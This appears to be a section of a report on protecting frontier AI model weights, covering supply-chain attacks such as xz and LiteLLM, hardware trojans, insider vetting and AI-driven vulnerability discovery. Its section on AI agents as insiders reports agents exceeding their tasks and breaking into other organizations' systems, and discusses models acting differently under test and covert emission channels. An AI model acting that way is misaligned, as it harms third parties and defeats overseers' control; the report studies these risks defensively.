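Real attackers have usually found easier routes than Thompson's. SolarWinds sells Orion, a program for monitoring networks. Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service hacked the company, according to *Cybersecurity* (2022), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office. SolarWinds found that the intruders never touched its source code repository. They put a program on its build system that waited until a build opened certain source files, then swapped in altered ones just before compilation (Krebs on Security, 2021). SolarWinds then signed the altered Orion and sent it out as an ordinary update.

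The intruders tested this in October 2019 and put their backdoor into releases from March to June 2020. Up to 18,000 customers downloaded one of these releases, though SolarWinds estimates that the intruders used the backdoor to hack fewer than 100. According to GAO, nobody noticed until November 2020, when the security company FireEye detected an intrusion in its own systems. SolarWinds at first dated the earliest suspicious activity to September 2019, but later found that the intruders had been inside its network for at least nine months before their October test.

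The attacker in the xz case became a trusted developer instead of breaking in. xz is a compression library that most Linux systems include, and Lasse Collin maintained it as an unpaid hobby. Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) begins in October 2021, when someone calling himself Jia Tan sent a harmless improvement. Other people, probably invented, complained that Collin was too slow and should hand over the project. By the end of 2022 Jia Tan could change the code directly, and in March 2023 he published his first release.

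The backdoor came in the release of February 24, 2024. Most of it was hidden in files that looked like test data, and the script that activated it was only in the packaged release, not in the public repository. The backdoor would have let the attacker run commands on many Linux servers without logging in. Andres Freund, a software developer, noticed that remote logins were using too much processor time, with one test taking 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. His report, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024), made the discovery public 34 days after the release, before most Linux distributions had adopted the new version outside their test editions.

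More recent attacks have hit software used in AI work. LiteLLM is a library that lets a program use many companies' AI models through one interface. In March 2026, criminals compromised Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM ran as part of its build process. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* (2026) reports that Trivy's maker had replaced its credentials after an earlier breach, but not all at once, so the attacker could have used an old one to steal the new ones. The *Incident Report* (2026) from PyPI, the public repository for Python packages, traces the malicious LiteLLM releases to an access token exposed through Trivy.

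The two malicious releases were downloaded 46,996 times in the 46 minutes they were available, according to a count cited in *LiteLLM Hack* (Willison, 2026). Of the 2,337 packages that depended on LiteLLM, 88 percent had no version restriction that would have excluded the malicious releases. Callum McMahon, a researcher at FutureSearch, raised the alarm after the malware disrupted his computer. In August, the security company Hudson Rock linked an archive stolen in the attack to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of AWS, Samsung and Cisco.

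LiteLLM suffered its second supply chain attack of 2026 on October 21. According to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026), the attacker used three LiteLLM engineers' accounts, one to change the release process, another to approve the change, and the third to delete records. The attacker seems to have taken all three engineers' access tokens from the logs of one exposed server. LiteLLM has seen an AI coding tool include such tokens in its responses, which may then end up in logs. Requiring two people to approve each release didn't help, because the attacker could steal both people's tokens from the same place.

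| Case | Where the change entered | How long it lasted | A check that might have caught it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds | Build system | About eight months after the first affected release | Rebuilding from the repository on separate machines |
| xz | A trusted maintainer | 34 days | Comparing the release with the repository, at least for the script |
| LiteLLM, March | A stolen publishing token | 46 minutes | Accepting only releases that match the repository |
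| LiteLLM, October | Three engineers' accounts | 104 minutes on PyPI | Checking which repository the build used |

None of these reports describes a theft of model weights. But the LiteLLM malware collected credentials for cloud services and Kubernetes, which an intruder could use to start a job that loads a model and copies it. SolarWinds points out that the backdoor in its software could do nothing on servers without internet access, since it couldn't contact the attackers. An isolated site would have the same protection against theft, though not against sabotage.

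These attacks were found because they caused problems that people noticed. FireEye was investigating its own break-in, Freund was looking into slow logins, and McMahon's computer stopped working properly. More careful attackers would leave fewer such signs, and nobody knows how many of them have succeeded.

### What signatures, rebuilds and parts lists prove

A signature proves that whoever made a release had the signing key. LiteLLM (2026) writes that its own pipeline "built, signed and published" the malicious October version, so anyone who checked the signature would have accepted it. SolarWinds' customers had the same problem.

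Signed provenance records where a program came from. The best-known scheme is SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), which Google introduced in 2021. At its first build level, the producer supplies a record of how the program was built. At the second, a hosted build service creates and signs the record. At the third, the service also isolates builds from each other and prevents them from accessing the signing key.

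Provenance helps only if somebody compares it with what they expected. The build records for LiteLLM's October container image named the source repository as "Berri-AI/litellm", but the real one is "BerriAI/litellm", without the hyphen. An automatic check for the exact name would have rejected the image. Provenance would have done little to stop Jia Tan, who was authorized to publish xz and whose malicious test files were in the genuine repository.

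In a reproducible build, anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets an identical file. Independent groups can then rebuild a program and compare results, so an attacker has to corrupt all of their build machines to go unnoticed. SolarWinds now does something similar internally, building its software in three separate environments with different credentials. A match doesn't show that the source is harmless. If all the builders use the same compromised compiler, it doesn't even show that the file does what the source specifies, so Wheeler's test is also needed.

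A software bill of materials lists a program's components and their versions. Within minutes of a warning, it helps an operator find every server that has the bad version of LiteLLM. It gives no protection before the warning, and it can be wrong or incomplete.

| Evidence | What it proves, if done properly | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | The key holder's system signed this file | Whether an intruder was using that system |
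| Signed provenance | Which service built the file, and from which source | Whether the source or the service is honest |
| Reproducible build | The file matches the source | Whether the source and compiler are honest |
| Diverse double-compiling | The compiler matches its source | Whether that source is honest |
| Bill of materials | What the supplier says is inside | Whether the list is complete and the parts are safe |

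A large share of open-source software can already be reproduced. In *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?*, Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2025) rebuilt 709,816 packages from versions of the Nix software collection published between 2017 and 2023. Between 69 and 91 percent came out identical, depending on the version, and the rate rose over time. Build dates stored in the files caused about 15 percent of the failures, a problem that is easy to fix.

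Even when 91 percent of packages can be reproduced, an attacker can hide tampering in the rest. If 45 of a server's 500 packages never matched for innocent reasons, an attacker could alter one of them and the mismatch would surprise nobody. The figure also covers only software with public source code. A buyer cannot reproduce any of the closed firmware in GPUs, network cards and drives.

A cautious operator can also accept only exact, approved versions of each package. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) explains that users of its official container image were unaffected in March because the image used fixed versions of its dependencies.

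### From chip design to delivery

A GPU passes through more organizations than most programs do. In *Part II* (2025), a report on hardware that could verify how AI chips are used, Petrie and Aarne note that several manufacturers make components for each accelerator and that the designs are generally proprietary.

| Stage | Who could alter the GPU | What a check can find |
|---|---|---|
| Design tools | Makers of chip-design software, the designer's own staff | A mismatch between design and circuit, if another company's tool does the comparison |
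| Licensed circuit blocks | The outside firms that design them | Suspicious logic, if the license gives reviewers the source |
| Foundry | Staff who prepare the masks or run the plant | Changed circuits, by comparing microscope images with the layout |
| Memory | Makers of the memory stacks | The same, if the maker shares its layout |
| Packaging | Plants that join the GPU and memory | Extra or replaced chips, by X-ray |
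| Board assembly | Contract manufacturers and parts suppliers | Extra or replaced parts, by X-ray or photographs of a reference board |
| Shipping | Carriers, warehouse staff, governments along the route | Broken seals, replaced chips that fail attestation |

A hidden malicious circuit, or hardware trojan, is hard to find by running the chip. Suppose a licensed block contains a circuit that activates only when it receives a particular 64-bit number. A tester trying a billion numbers a second would need about 585 years to try them all. Reading the block's design would be much quicker, but Wheeler points out that contracts can forbid chip designers from seeing the details of the blocks they license.

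Inspecting a finished chip can reveal most small changes to its layout. In *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Moos and colleagues, 2023), one team made 40 small changes to the layouts of four chips, and another tried to find them by comparing electron-microscope images of the chips with the layouts. The second team found 37, including every change in the three chips with larger features (90, 65 and 40 nanometers), and missed three in the 28-nanometer chip. It also raised about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million standard cells, the small building blocks of a circuit.

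Current AI accelerators have much smaller features and far more cells than the four chips in the study. At the same rate of false alarms, a chip with a billion cells would produce over 300,000, and someone would have to investigate each one. The study's only misses were in the most modern chip, which suggests that detection gets harder on newer chips. Better microscopes and automated analysis might make up for this, but the published results don't show that.

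Some hardware trojans barely change a chip's layout. *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (Becker et al., 2013) describes one made by altering only the chemical treatment of a few transistors in a design based on Intel's random-number generator. The wiring looked the same and the circuit passed its standard tests, but an attacker could have guessed its output far more easily. *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits* (Sugawara et al., 2014) then showed that a suitable electron-microscope technique reveals such changes, so inspectors can apparently find even subtle trojans if they know what to look for.

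Removing a chip's layers to photograph them destroys it, so a chip installed in the rack can't have been inspected this way. The buyer also doesn't have the layout to compare the photographs with. Even the designer may not have all of it, because Wheeler writes that foundries may adjust a layout during manufacturing in ways they don't disclose to the designer. NVIDIA can probably check its foundry to some extent, but a buyer has no comparable way to check NVIDIA.

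Destroying a few samples to inspect them is enough if the attacker changed the masks, the templates from which the foundry prints circuits, because every chip then has the same alteration. It is nearly useless if the attacker swaps a few chips later. If 10 of a site's 100,000 GPUs have been replaced, inspecting 1,000 at random gives the operator about a 10 percent chance of finding even one of the ten. A 95 percent chance would require destroying about 26,000. Non-destructive checks are therefore essential after chips leave the foundry. Attestation helps with the GPU itself, since a replacement would need a valid certificate from NVIDIA, but it doesn't detect an extra component attached nearby.

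Memory deserves more attention than it gets, because each memory stack beside the GPU has a base chip through which all the stack's data passes, including the unencrypted weights. A trojan in that chip could read or change the weights, but it would have trouble sending them anywhere without help from another component.

States have tampered with shipments. A 2010 US National Security Agency document that Edward Snowden leaked describes how the agency intercepted servers and routers on their way to its targets, installed implants in them, and sent them on. Photographs published with the document show staff opening a Cisco box. An attack at this stage needs no cooperation from the manufacturer and affects only the chosen buyer.

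### The disputed Supermicro report

In October 2018, Bloomberg Businessweek reported in *The Big Hack* that Chinese agents had added tiny spy chips to server boards made for Supermicro, and that the boards had reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon. The story relied on unnamed sources, and Apple, Amazon and Supermicro all denied it in unusual detail. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said they had no reason to doubt Apple's and Amazon's denials, and an outside firm hired by Supermicro found no malicious hardware on the boards it tested. Bloomberg stood by its reporting and published a longer version in 2021.

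Nobody has publicly produced one of the chips, despite many years and thousands of boards available to examine. This is a strong reason to doubt the story as told, though a small targeted operation could leave few boards to find. Researchers have since shown that such an implant is technically possible, but that does not make either account of what happened at Supermicro more likely. The case is more useful as evidence of how hard these disputes are to resolve, because the public had no agreed reference design to compare with the boards and no independent inspector whom both sides accepted.

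### Few suppliers to check, and few to fall back on

The supply chain for AI chips depends on a handful of companies. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) says this makes the chips easier for governments to track. It should also make the supply chain easier to secure, because a government could place inspectors in a few foundries and packaging plants, and a few large vendors could afford better protection than many small ones.

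One failure at a supplier can affect all its customers. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike accidentally crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. An attacker who controlled NVIDIA's firmware releases could reach most of the world's AI datacenters in a similar way. Stealing the company's signing keys would also undermine the attestation meant to detect the altered firmware.

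Adding suppliers makes an individual site less secure if any one of them could expose the weights, but more secure if an attacker has to get past equipment from several of them in turn. Suppose each supplier has a 2 percent chance of a serious compromise in a year, independently of the others. A datacenter that needs five suppliers, any of which could expose the weights, has about a 10 percent chance of at least one such compromise, compared with 2 percent for a datacenter that needs only one. If an attacker has to get past equipment from two suppliers, as with the paired encryption devices in the SL5 design, the chance that both are compromised is 0.04 percent.

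For a whole country, whether AI companies should share a supplier depends partly on whether theft or sabotage is the bigger worry. If five companies share one supplier, there is a 2 percent chance that all of them are exposed at once. If each has its own, the chance that at least one is exposed rises to about 10 percent, but a simultaneous compromise of all five becomes extremely unlikely. Separate suppliers therefore suit a thief who wants any frontier model, while a shared supplier suits a state that wants to disable a rival's whole AI industry.

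### Working around parts that nobody can check

Buyers can't verify most of the hardware, so limiting what an altered part can do may be more practical. Petrie and Aarne propose placing a small processor with an open, auditable design on the data path between an accelerator and the network. The processor is mainly meant to verify claims about how a chip is used, and it doesn't require trusting the accelerator's inner workings. A similar device could encrypt everything that leaves a GPU and block traffic to unapproved destinations, which would make it hard for a trojan in the GPU to send the weights out.

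Petrie and Aarne estimate that if chip makers built the processor into their accelerators, the new chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to replace older ones in frontier work. Modified network cards could arrive sooner. The processor would itself have to come from a foundry, though it could be simple enough to inspect thoroughly.

Such a device wouldn't stop a trojan that corrupts calculations. To detect one, an operator could borrow Wheeler's idea and repeat some of the training steps on another company's chips. Scher and Thiergart describe a related check for treaties, in which inspectors partly rerun a declared job in a datacenter that both sides trust. But different chips round numbers differently, so the results won't match bit for bit even without a trojan. The operator has to accept small differences, and a saboteur could try to keep the trojan's errors small enough to pass.

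A few experiments would show how much of this distrust is justified. A GPU maker could give an independent laboratory the full layout of a current accelerator and some chips with secret alterations, as in the study by Puschner and colleagues, and publish how many alterations the laboratory found. If it found nearly all of them at a tolerable cost, the remaining obstacles to checking foundries would be money and access. For firmware, the maker could let two outside organizations rebuild each release from source on their own machines, and sign the release only when all the copies match. The methods for rebuilding firmware this way already exist, and buyers as large as the leading AI companies could ask for it in their next contracts.

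## People and AI agents with privileged access

Independent rebuilds can show that a firmware file matches its source, but an employee of the supplier still signs the file and someone at the datacenter installs it. Since 2023, Britain's official definition of an "insider" has covered everyone in an organization's workforce, according to RUSI's *Personnel Security Needs a Makeover*. The trusted computing base covers fewer people, only those who could break the security property by being dishonest, making a mistake, or letting someone steal their account.

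For the secrecy of the weights, these people fall into seven groups:

| Group | What one of them might do | What limits the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers with weight access | Copy or alter the weights | Tools that return results without exposing the weights |
| Infrastructure and security engineers | Grant themselves access, or approve software that copies the weights | Approval by a second person |
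| Cloud administrators | Read the weights in a server's memory | Confidential computing, against remote access |
| Site technicians | Remove a drive or attach a device to a server | Escorts, searches, encrypted drives |
| Vendor support staff | Install altered firmware during a repair | Escorts, signature checks |
| Builders | Hide a transmitter or leave a gap in the shielding | Inspections during construction |
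| Holders of suppliers' signing keys | Sign altered firmware that every customer's machines accept | The supplier's own controls |

No frontier AI company seems to publish how many people are in any of these groups. The total is probably in the hundreds for a company that trains its own models, but that is a guess.

Companies and their critics also disagree about who counts as an insider. Anthropic runs its models partly in other companies' datacenters, and its 2025 security standard didn't require it to stop attacks by some insiders. A forum post, *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, argued that "insiders" didn't include Amazon's or Google's staff, so Anthropic had promised protection against them too. An Anthropic employee replied that the standard did require protection against partners' staff who have physical access to the machines but no permission to read the weights.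 The employee thought Anthropic was meeting the standard, but didn't know all the details of how it had checked its partners' security.

The people who build a datacenter are easy to overlook because they leave before the first server arrives. The *SL5 Control Catalog*, a list of security measures for frontier AI development, includes optional ones for companies that don't trust their construction firms.

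### The Linwei Ding case

The best-documented insider case at an AI company is that of Linwei Ding, a software engineer whom Google hired in 2019. Between May 2022 and May 2023, he uploaded more than 500 confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account, according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). Prosecutors raised the number to more than 1,000 in a later indictment. The files described Google's AI chips, its custom network card, and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer, and none of the charges concerned model weights.

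A Chinese startup offered Ding the job of chief technology officer a few months after the uploads began, and in 2023 he founded his own company in China. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that he did not tell Google about either. Prosecutors said that while he was in China promoting his company, an intern used his Google badge to make it look like he was at the office. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he left Google, he downloaded the files to his own computer.

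In January 2026, a jury convicted former Google engineer Linwei Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts in August because prosecutors hadn't proved that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit China's government. On September 1, Chhabria sentenced him to one day less than 12 months in prison and ordered him to pay more than $189,000 in restitution. The standard sentencing range was zero to six months, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. Ding is appealing, and the US State Department has since sanctioned his business network, as MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports.

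According to the original 2024 indictment, Google restricted access to its buildings with badges and monitored some of the data leaving its network. A badge record does not show who used the badge. Ding copied text from the files into a notes program on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded the PDFs, which helped him avoid immediate detection.

Chhabria called the theft a "systematic, brazen effort" at sentencing. But in August he had called it "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. If the August description is right, the case is more worrying for defenders, because even a disorganized thief kept uploading for nearly a year.

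The Ding case is better evidence about theft of research know-how than about theft of weights. Ding needed many of these documents for his job, and documents are small enough to send out even under a strict limit on the speed of outgoing data. The experts RAND consulted rated human routes to stealing know-how, such as recruiting or deceiving staff, as highly feasible even for the weakest attackers. Weights are easier to protect from a single employee because a company can require a second person to approve any access to them.

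### What two-person approval changes

Anthropic introduced such a rule for access to its weights in May 2025, as one of more than 100 security controls listed in Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections*. Suppose N employees have access, and each has a probability q of being corrupt, independently of the others. If one corrupt person is enough, the chance that the company has a problem is

P₁ = 1 − (1 − q)^N

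If the theft takes two corrupt people, we also subtract the chance that exactly one of the N is corrupt:

P₂ = 1 − (1 − q)^N − Nq(1 − q)^(N − 1)

The table assumes that q is 0.1 percent, or one person in a thousand.

| Staff with access (N) | One corrupt person is enough | A corrupt pair is needed |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 39% | 9% |
| 50 | 4.9% | 0.12% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.004% |

With 500 staff, two-person approval cuts the risk to less than a quarter, and it works much better in a small group. Reducing the staff from 500 to 50 lowers the risk from a single person about eightfold and the risk from a pair about 76-fold. A company that adopts the rule therefore has even more reason to keep the list of approved people short.

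The 9 percent figure is probably too high in one respect, since two corrupt employees have to find each other before they can work together. But it may be too low in another, because a state that recruits one employee can use that person to help recruit a second.

A thief can also deceive the second person instead of recruiting an accomplice. Suppose a lone corrupt employee has a 30 percent chance of persuading an honest colleague to approve a harmful request, perhaps by describing it as an urgent repair. With 500 staff, the total risk rises from 9 to 18 percent. If the employee can keep asking different colleagues until one agrees, the risk approaches the original 39 percent.

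A single stolen administrator account can defeat the two-person approval rule if it can add approvers or turn off the approval system. If the chance of such a theft is 5 percent, a company with 50 approved staff has a total risk of 5.1 percent instead of 0.12 percent. Almost all of that risk comes from the administrator account, so reducing the number of approved staff further would barely lower it. The October attack on LiteLLM bypassed two-person approval without using an administrator account.

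Thiergart and colleagues suggest enforcing approval with cryptography, for example by splitting a decryption key so that neither half works alone. An administrator who edits the list of approvers still lacks the other half. The protection lasts only while the halves stay apart, so the device that joins them has to be in the trusted base. Their draft also requires at least one of the two people to come from the most thoroughly vetted tier of staff.

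### The five vetting tiers

Vetting is meant to lower q. In the example with 500 staff, halving q to 0.05 percent would reduce the risk of a corrupt pair from 9 to 2.6 percent. But nobody has measured q or how much vetting lowers it.

The SL5 Task Force sorts staff into five Sensitivity Levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, according to what they can access. Everyone fills in a "Private SF-86", which is modeled on the US government's security clearance form but checked only against sources a private employer may lawfully use.

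| Tier | Access | Main checks and duties |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 | Ordinary company systems | Confidentiality agreement, periodic criminal checks, new screening every 18 months |
| SenL-2 | Somewhat more sensitive | Same kinds of checks and agreements as SenL-1 |
| SenL-3 | More sensitive | Must report foreign contacts; limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Highly sensitive | Interviews with the employee and references; must report travel |
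| SenL-5 | Custodians of the weights | Intensive monitoring, limits on later jobs, new screening every 13 months |

Only SenL-5 staff may enter the shielded areas without an escort, and two authorized people must be present at all times. Everyone else, including vendors' repair staff, needs a SenL-5 escort throughout the visit.

These rules limit how far a company can shrink the group. Keeping two people in one area around the clock takes 336 staff hours a week, which requires at least nine people working 40 hours each, before holidays and sick leave. At a site where hardware fails every day, escorting repairs would require many more people. A company with several sites would probably need dozens of SenL-5 staff, which is still far fewer than 500.

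Ding's case shows how hard it is to catch someone this way. Prosecutors said he began stealing three years after Google hired him, so a check at hiring probably wouldn't have found anything. His uploads lasted less than 12 months, so they could all have fallen between two screenings even at the SenL-5 interval. The SenL-3 rules on foreign contacts and second jobs cover what he was doing, but they rely partly on employees to report it, and he didn't. Continuous monitoring would have had a better chance of catching him.

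### What private employers may check

A private company can't obtain government clearances for its staff on its own. RAND explains that an applicant must have a government agency as a sponsor and a work-related need for classified information. Thiergart also considers the US process too slow for the AI industry.

State law restricts how companies can do their own vetting. Most frontier companies are headquartered in California, where the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act applies if an employer hires an outside firm to investigate someone's background. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* explains that the employer must disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry, get written permission, and give the person a right to request a copy of the report. This makes it hard to check for ties to foreign intelligence, because a spy could use the report to learn what the company knows.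 Thiergart and colleagues add that privacy laws in California and Illinois may limit the monitoring of staff after hiring.

Excluding foreigners would be a crude solution and would shut out many skilled researchers. Just Security cites an estimate that, as of July 2023, about 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States were born or educated abroad. In June 2026, the Commerce Department required a license before any foreign person could use two of Anthropic's models. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it suspended access for everyone, and its own foreign employees lost access too. The department lifted the rule on June 30.

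Just Security recommends basing checks on a person's access, contacts and conduct instead of nationality. Most employees would need only a check of immigration status and official lists, while the few who could move raw weights would face a detailed questionnaire and continuous vetting. The government could help under a June 2026 presidential memorandum that mentions "assisting with personnel vetting". The government could keep the sensitive information and tell the company only whether it recommends granting access.

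The SL5 Task Force is now developing both options. *Personnel Screening*, a later version of its screening rule, says that a government partnership offers the strongest assurance and that companies without one can use the five tiers. It calls vetting at the highest tiers an active area of research, so the personnel part of the SL5 design is still unfinished.

### Why AI agents are on the list

AI agents are models that carry out tasks by writing code, running commands and using other programs. At some AI companies they now do a lot of the work that used to require a trusted engineer. Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that its Claude models had written more than 80 percent of the code merged into its shared codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. These are Anthropic's own figures, and they don't measure how important the code was.

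Like an employee, an AI agent belongs in the trusted base if its credentials or its code could break the security property, even if it has no bad intentions. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) notes that the US government's definition of insider risk covers harm done "wittingly or unwittingly", and argues that AI models will pose the same insider risks as staff. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their agents had gone beyond their tasks and broken into other organizations' systems.

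Martin and Mercer (2025) argue in *I'm Sorry Dave* that lessons from personnel security can help with AI insiders. Some of these lessons transfer well. An agent can have its own account with narrow permissions, and a company can require a person's approval for its riskiest actions. Just Security recommends that companies log all inputs and outputs of their internal models, which would be intolerable surveillance for staff but is fairly easy for agents. Background checks and interviews are of little use for agents.

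Tests can partly replace them, because a company can put a model through the same situation thousands of times. If it behaves well in 3,000 independent trials, we can be 95 percent confident that its failure rate is below 0.1 percent. But at a failure rate of 0.1 percent, agents that carry out a million tasks a month would still fail 1,000 times a month. The trials also have to resemble real work, and a model that recognizes a test may behave differently in it.

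Copies of a model aren't independent in the way that employees roughly are, because they all share any fault in the model's weights. Suppose there is a 0.1 percent chance that a model has a hidden tendency to approve sabotage. If one copy writes a change and another reviews it, the chance that both are faulty is still 0.1 percent. For two independent employees, each with the same 0.1 percent chance, it would be one in a million. Two different models could also share a fault if they learned from the same data.

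Staff could review agents' code instead, but when Claude writes 80 percent of the code, they have to review four lines of it for every line they write themselves, and tired reviewers are easier to deceive. A company could test its reviewers by secretly planting harmful changes in agents' code and counting how many they catch.

The SL5 draft avoids part of the problem by keeping agents' experiments outside the Weight Enclaves, so these agents are mostly outside the trusted base for secrecy. They re-enter it if people approve their code to run inside an enclave, or if one of them obtains an administrator's credentials. The draft also raises the possibility that an advanced model could send messages by varying its hardware's electromagnetic emissions, another reason to shield the racks. It has no measures specifically for misaligned models yet, though Thiergart and colleagues expect to add some.

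Agents are much harder to leave out of the trusted computing base when the goal is to protect the integrity of the next model. If a model helps write the training code for its successor, someone who tampers with that model may be able to corrupt the successor too, much as Thompson's compiler passed its hidden changes on to the compilers it built. People can read the code a model writes, but they can't read its weights in the same way to find out what it might do later.

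Thiergart doubts that any containment could indefinitely hold an AI far more capable than people. She thinks strong containment is still worth building because it would give people time to find better solutions.

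## Whether AI that finds software flaws helps attackers or defenders more

The models that write a company's code can also search it for flaws, and attackers can use similar models. Dino Dai Zovi assumes that AI will make it 10 to 100 times easier for attackers to find and exploit flaws, which would make every unnecessary way into a system 10 to 100 times more of a liability. Ryan Hurst agrees in *Smaller, Provable, and on Hardware You Own and Operate*. He writes that companies could put off trimming an oversized trusted base because the excess was unlikely to matter on any given day, but that a delay they could tolerate over five years is too risky over six months.

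In the series model, 200 kinds of firmware, each with a 0.1 percent chance of being broken in a year, give an 18 percent chance that at least one is broken. If AI makes each break ten times likelier, that chance rises to 87 percent. Cutting the 200 kinds to 40 would lower the risk by 14 percentage points without this effect of AI and by 54 points with it.

Others expect AI to help defenders clean up the code they already have. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compares AI with fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of malformed inputs. Fuzzers did help attackers, as people had feared, but they are now a standard tool for defenders. Carlini and his colleagues, who work at Anthropic, expect the same of AI in the long run, though they concede that attackers may gain first. If defenders could cut each part's yearly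 risk to 0.01 percent, the combined risk from all 200 kinds of part would be only 2 percent, and removing parts would matter much less.

### What AI has found and fixed

DARPA tested automatic repair in its AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year contest for systems that find and patch flaws without human help. In the final in August 2025, seven teams' systems searched 54 million lines of real C and Java software in which the organizers had planted 63 flaws. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems found 54 of these and patched 43, taking 45 minutes per patch on average. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, and the teams supplied 11 patches for those.

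DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* counts any scored success as a task, including a proof that a flaw exists, so its figure of about $152 per task isn't the price of a repaired flaw. The teams spent $359,000 in total on computing and language models, or about $5,000 for each of the 72 flaws found. One system working alone might spend less per flaw, because all seven teams were searching the same code.

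CyberScoop reported that all 11 patches for real flaws were for Java programs and that the systems patched none of the six real flaws in C. That is a bad sign for firmware and operating-system kernels, which are mostly written in C. But six is a small sample, and the systems did about equally well in both languages overall.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, was much better at finding software flaws than earlier models. Carlini and colleagues report that, when asked to, it found and exploited unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The oldest, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old and would let a remote attacker crash machines. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. In an earlier experiment, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 model had turned flaws in Firefox into working exploits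 only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times.

Some of the flaws listed on Anthropic's (2026) public dashboard are in software that an AI datacenter may well depend on, including the Linux kernel, the encryption library OpenSSL, the container runtime runc, and Firecracker, which runs virtual machines.

Anthropic sells these models and publishes most of the figures itself, so outside checks are important. Security firms it hired had confirmed 94 percent of the 6,376 findings they had reviewed by November 2. The 94 percent includes real bugs that somebody had already reported or that maintainers are unlikely to fix. The maintainer of curl, a widely used data transfer tool, however, found that 19 of the 34 reports he checked weren't vulnerabilities and another six were minor, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws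 Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026).

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, 2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier rejects the claim that Mythos Preview finds flaws better than other models and criticizes Anthropic for withholding details. If he is right about other models, defenders are worse off, because attackers wouldn't need access to Mythos Preview.

So far there is little sign of attackers using the flaws that Anthropic reported. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) identifies 442 published flaws that Anthropic reported and lists only two that attackers are known to have exploited. VulnCheck sells data on exploited flaws, so it is well placed to count them, but it could easily miss a state that uses one quietly.

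### Attacks on a whole network

Finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to capture, and estimates that a person would need 20 hours to do it. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to capture the network, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

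In results published that May, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the simulation in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10 (AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*). With only ten attempts each, an improvement this large over the earlier version would appear nearly one time in five even if the two versions were equally capable. But the newer version also finished a second simulation that no model had finished before, so it probably was better.

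The simulated networks were small and had no active defenders. The models started with access to the network, and the tests didn't penalize them for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI therefore couldn't say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system. The results are most relevant to an AI datacenter where an intruder is already inside the management network and nobody is monitoring it. Even there, someone stealing the weights would have to get terabytes of data out.

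### How a repair backlog builds up

Between May 22 and November 2, 2026, the number of flaws Anthropic had reported to open-source projects rose from 1,596 to 5,087, and the number patched rose from 97 to 629. That is about 650 reports and 100 patches a month. At that rate of patching, the projects would need nearly four years to fix the flaws already reported.

The ratio of reports to patches has improved. The security company Tuskira found about 16.5 reports for every patch in the first nine weeks, according to Help Net Security's *What the AI patch gap means for enterprise security* (2026). Since May there have been about 6.6 reports per patch. VulnCheck gives a much lower total of 217 fixes because it counts only entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger. The true number is probably higher, since VulnCheck traced more than twice as many published flaws to Anthropic.

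Maintainers seem to be struggling to keep up. As of May, they had acknowledged 91 percent of the reports, based on the counts in Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*, but as of November they had acknowledged only 71 percent. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) says some maintainers asked the company to slow down because they needed more time to design patches.

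A patch also doesn't protect a system until its operator installs it. Tuskira estimates that three to five months pass between a private report and an installed fix at a typical company. Testing alone commonly takes two to six weeks for ordinary packages, and longer for embedded software.

During this time the patch can help attackers, because it shows where the flaw was. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview turned published fixes into working exploits without human help. Some fixes never reach users. Bressers (2026), in *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi*, discusses fixes that developers have made in a project's main code but left out of a released version. Missing fixes like these, once very hard to find, are now very easy to find.

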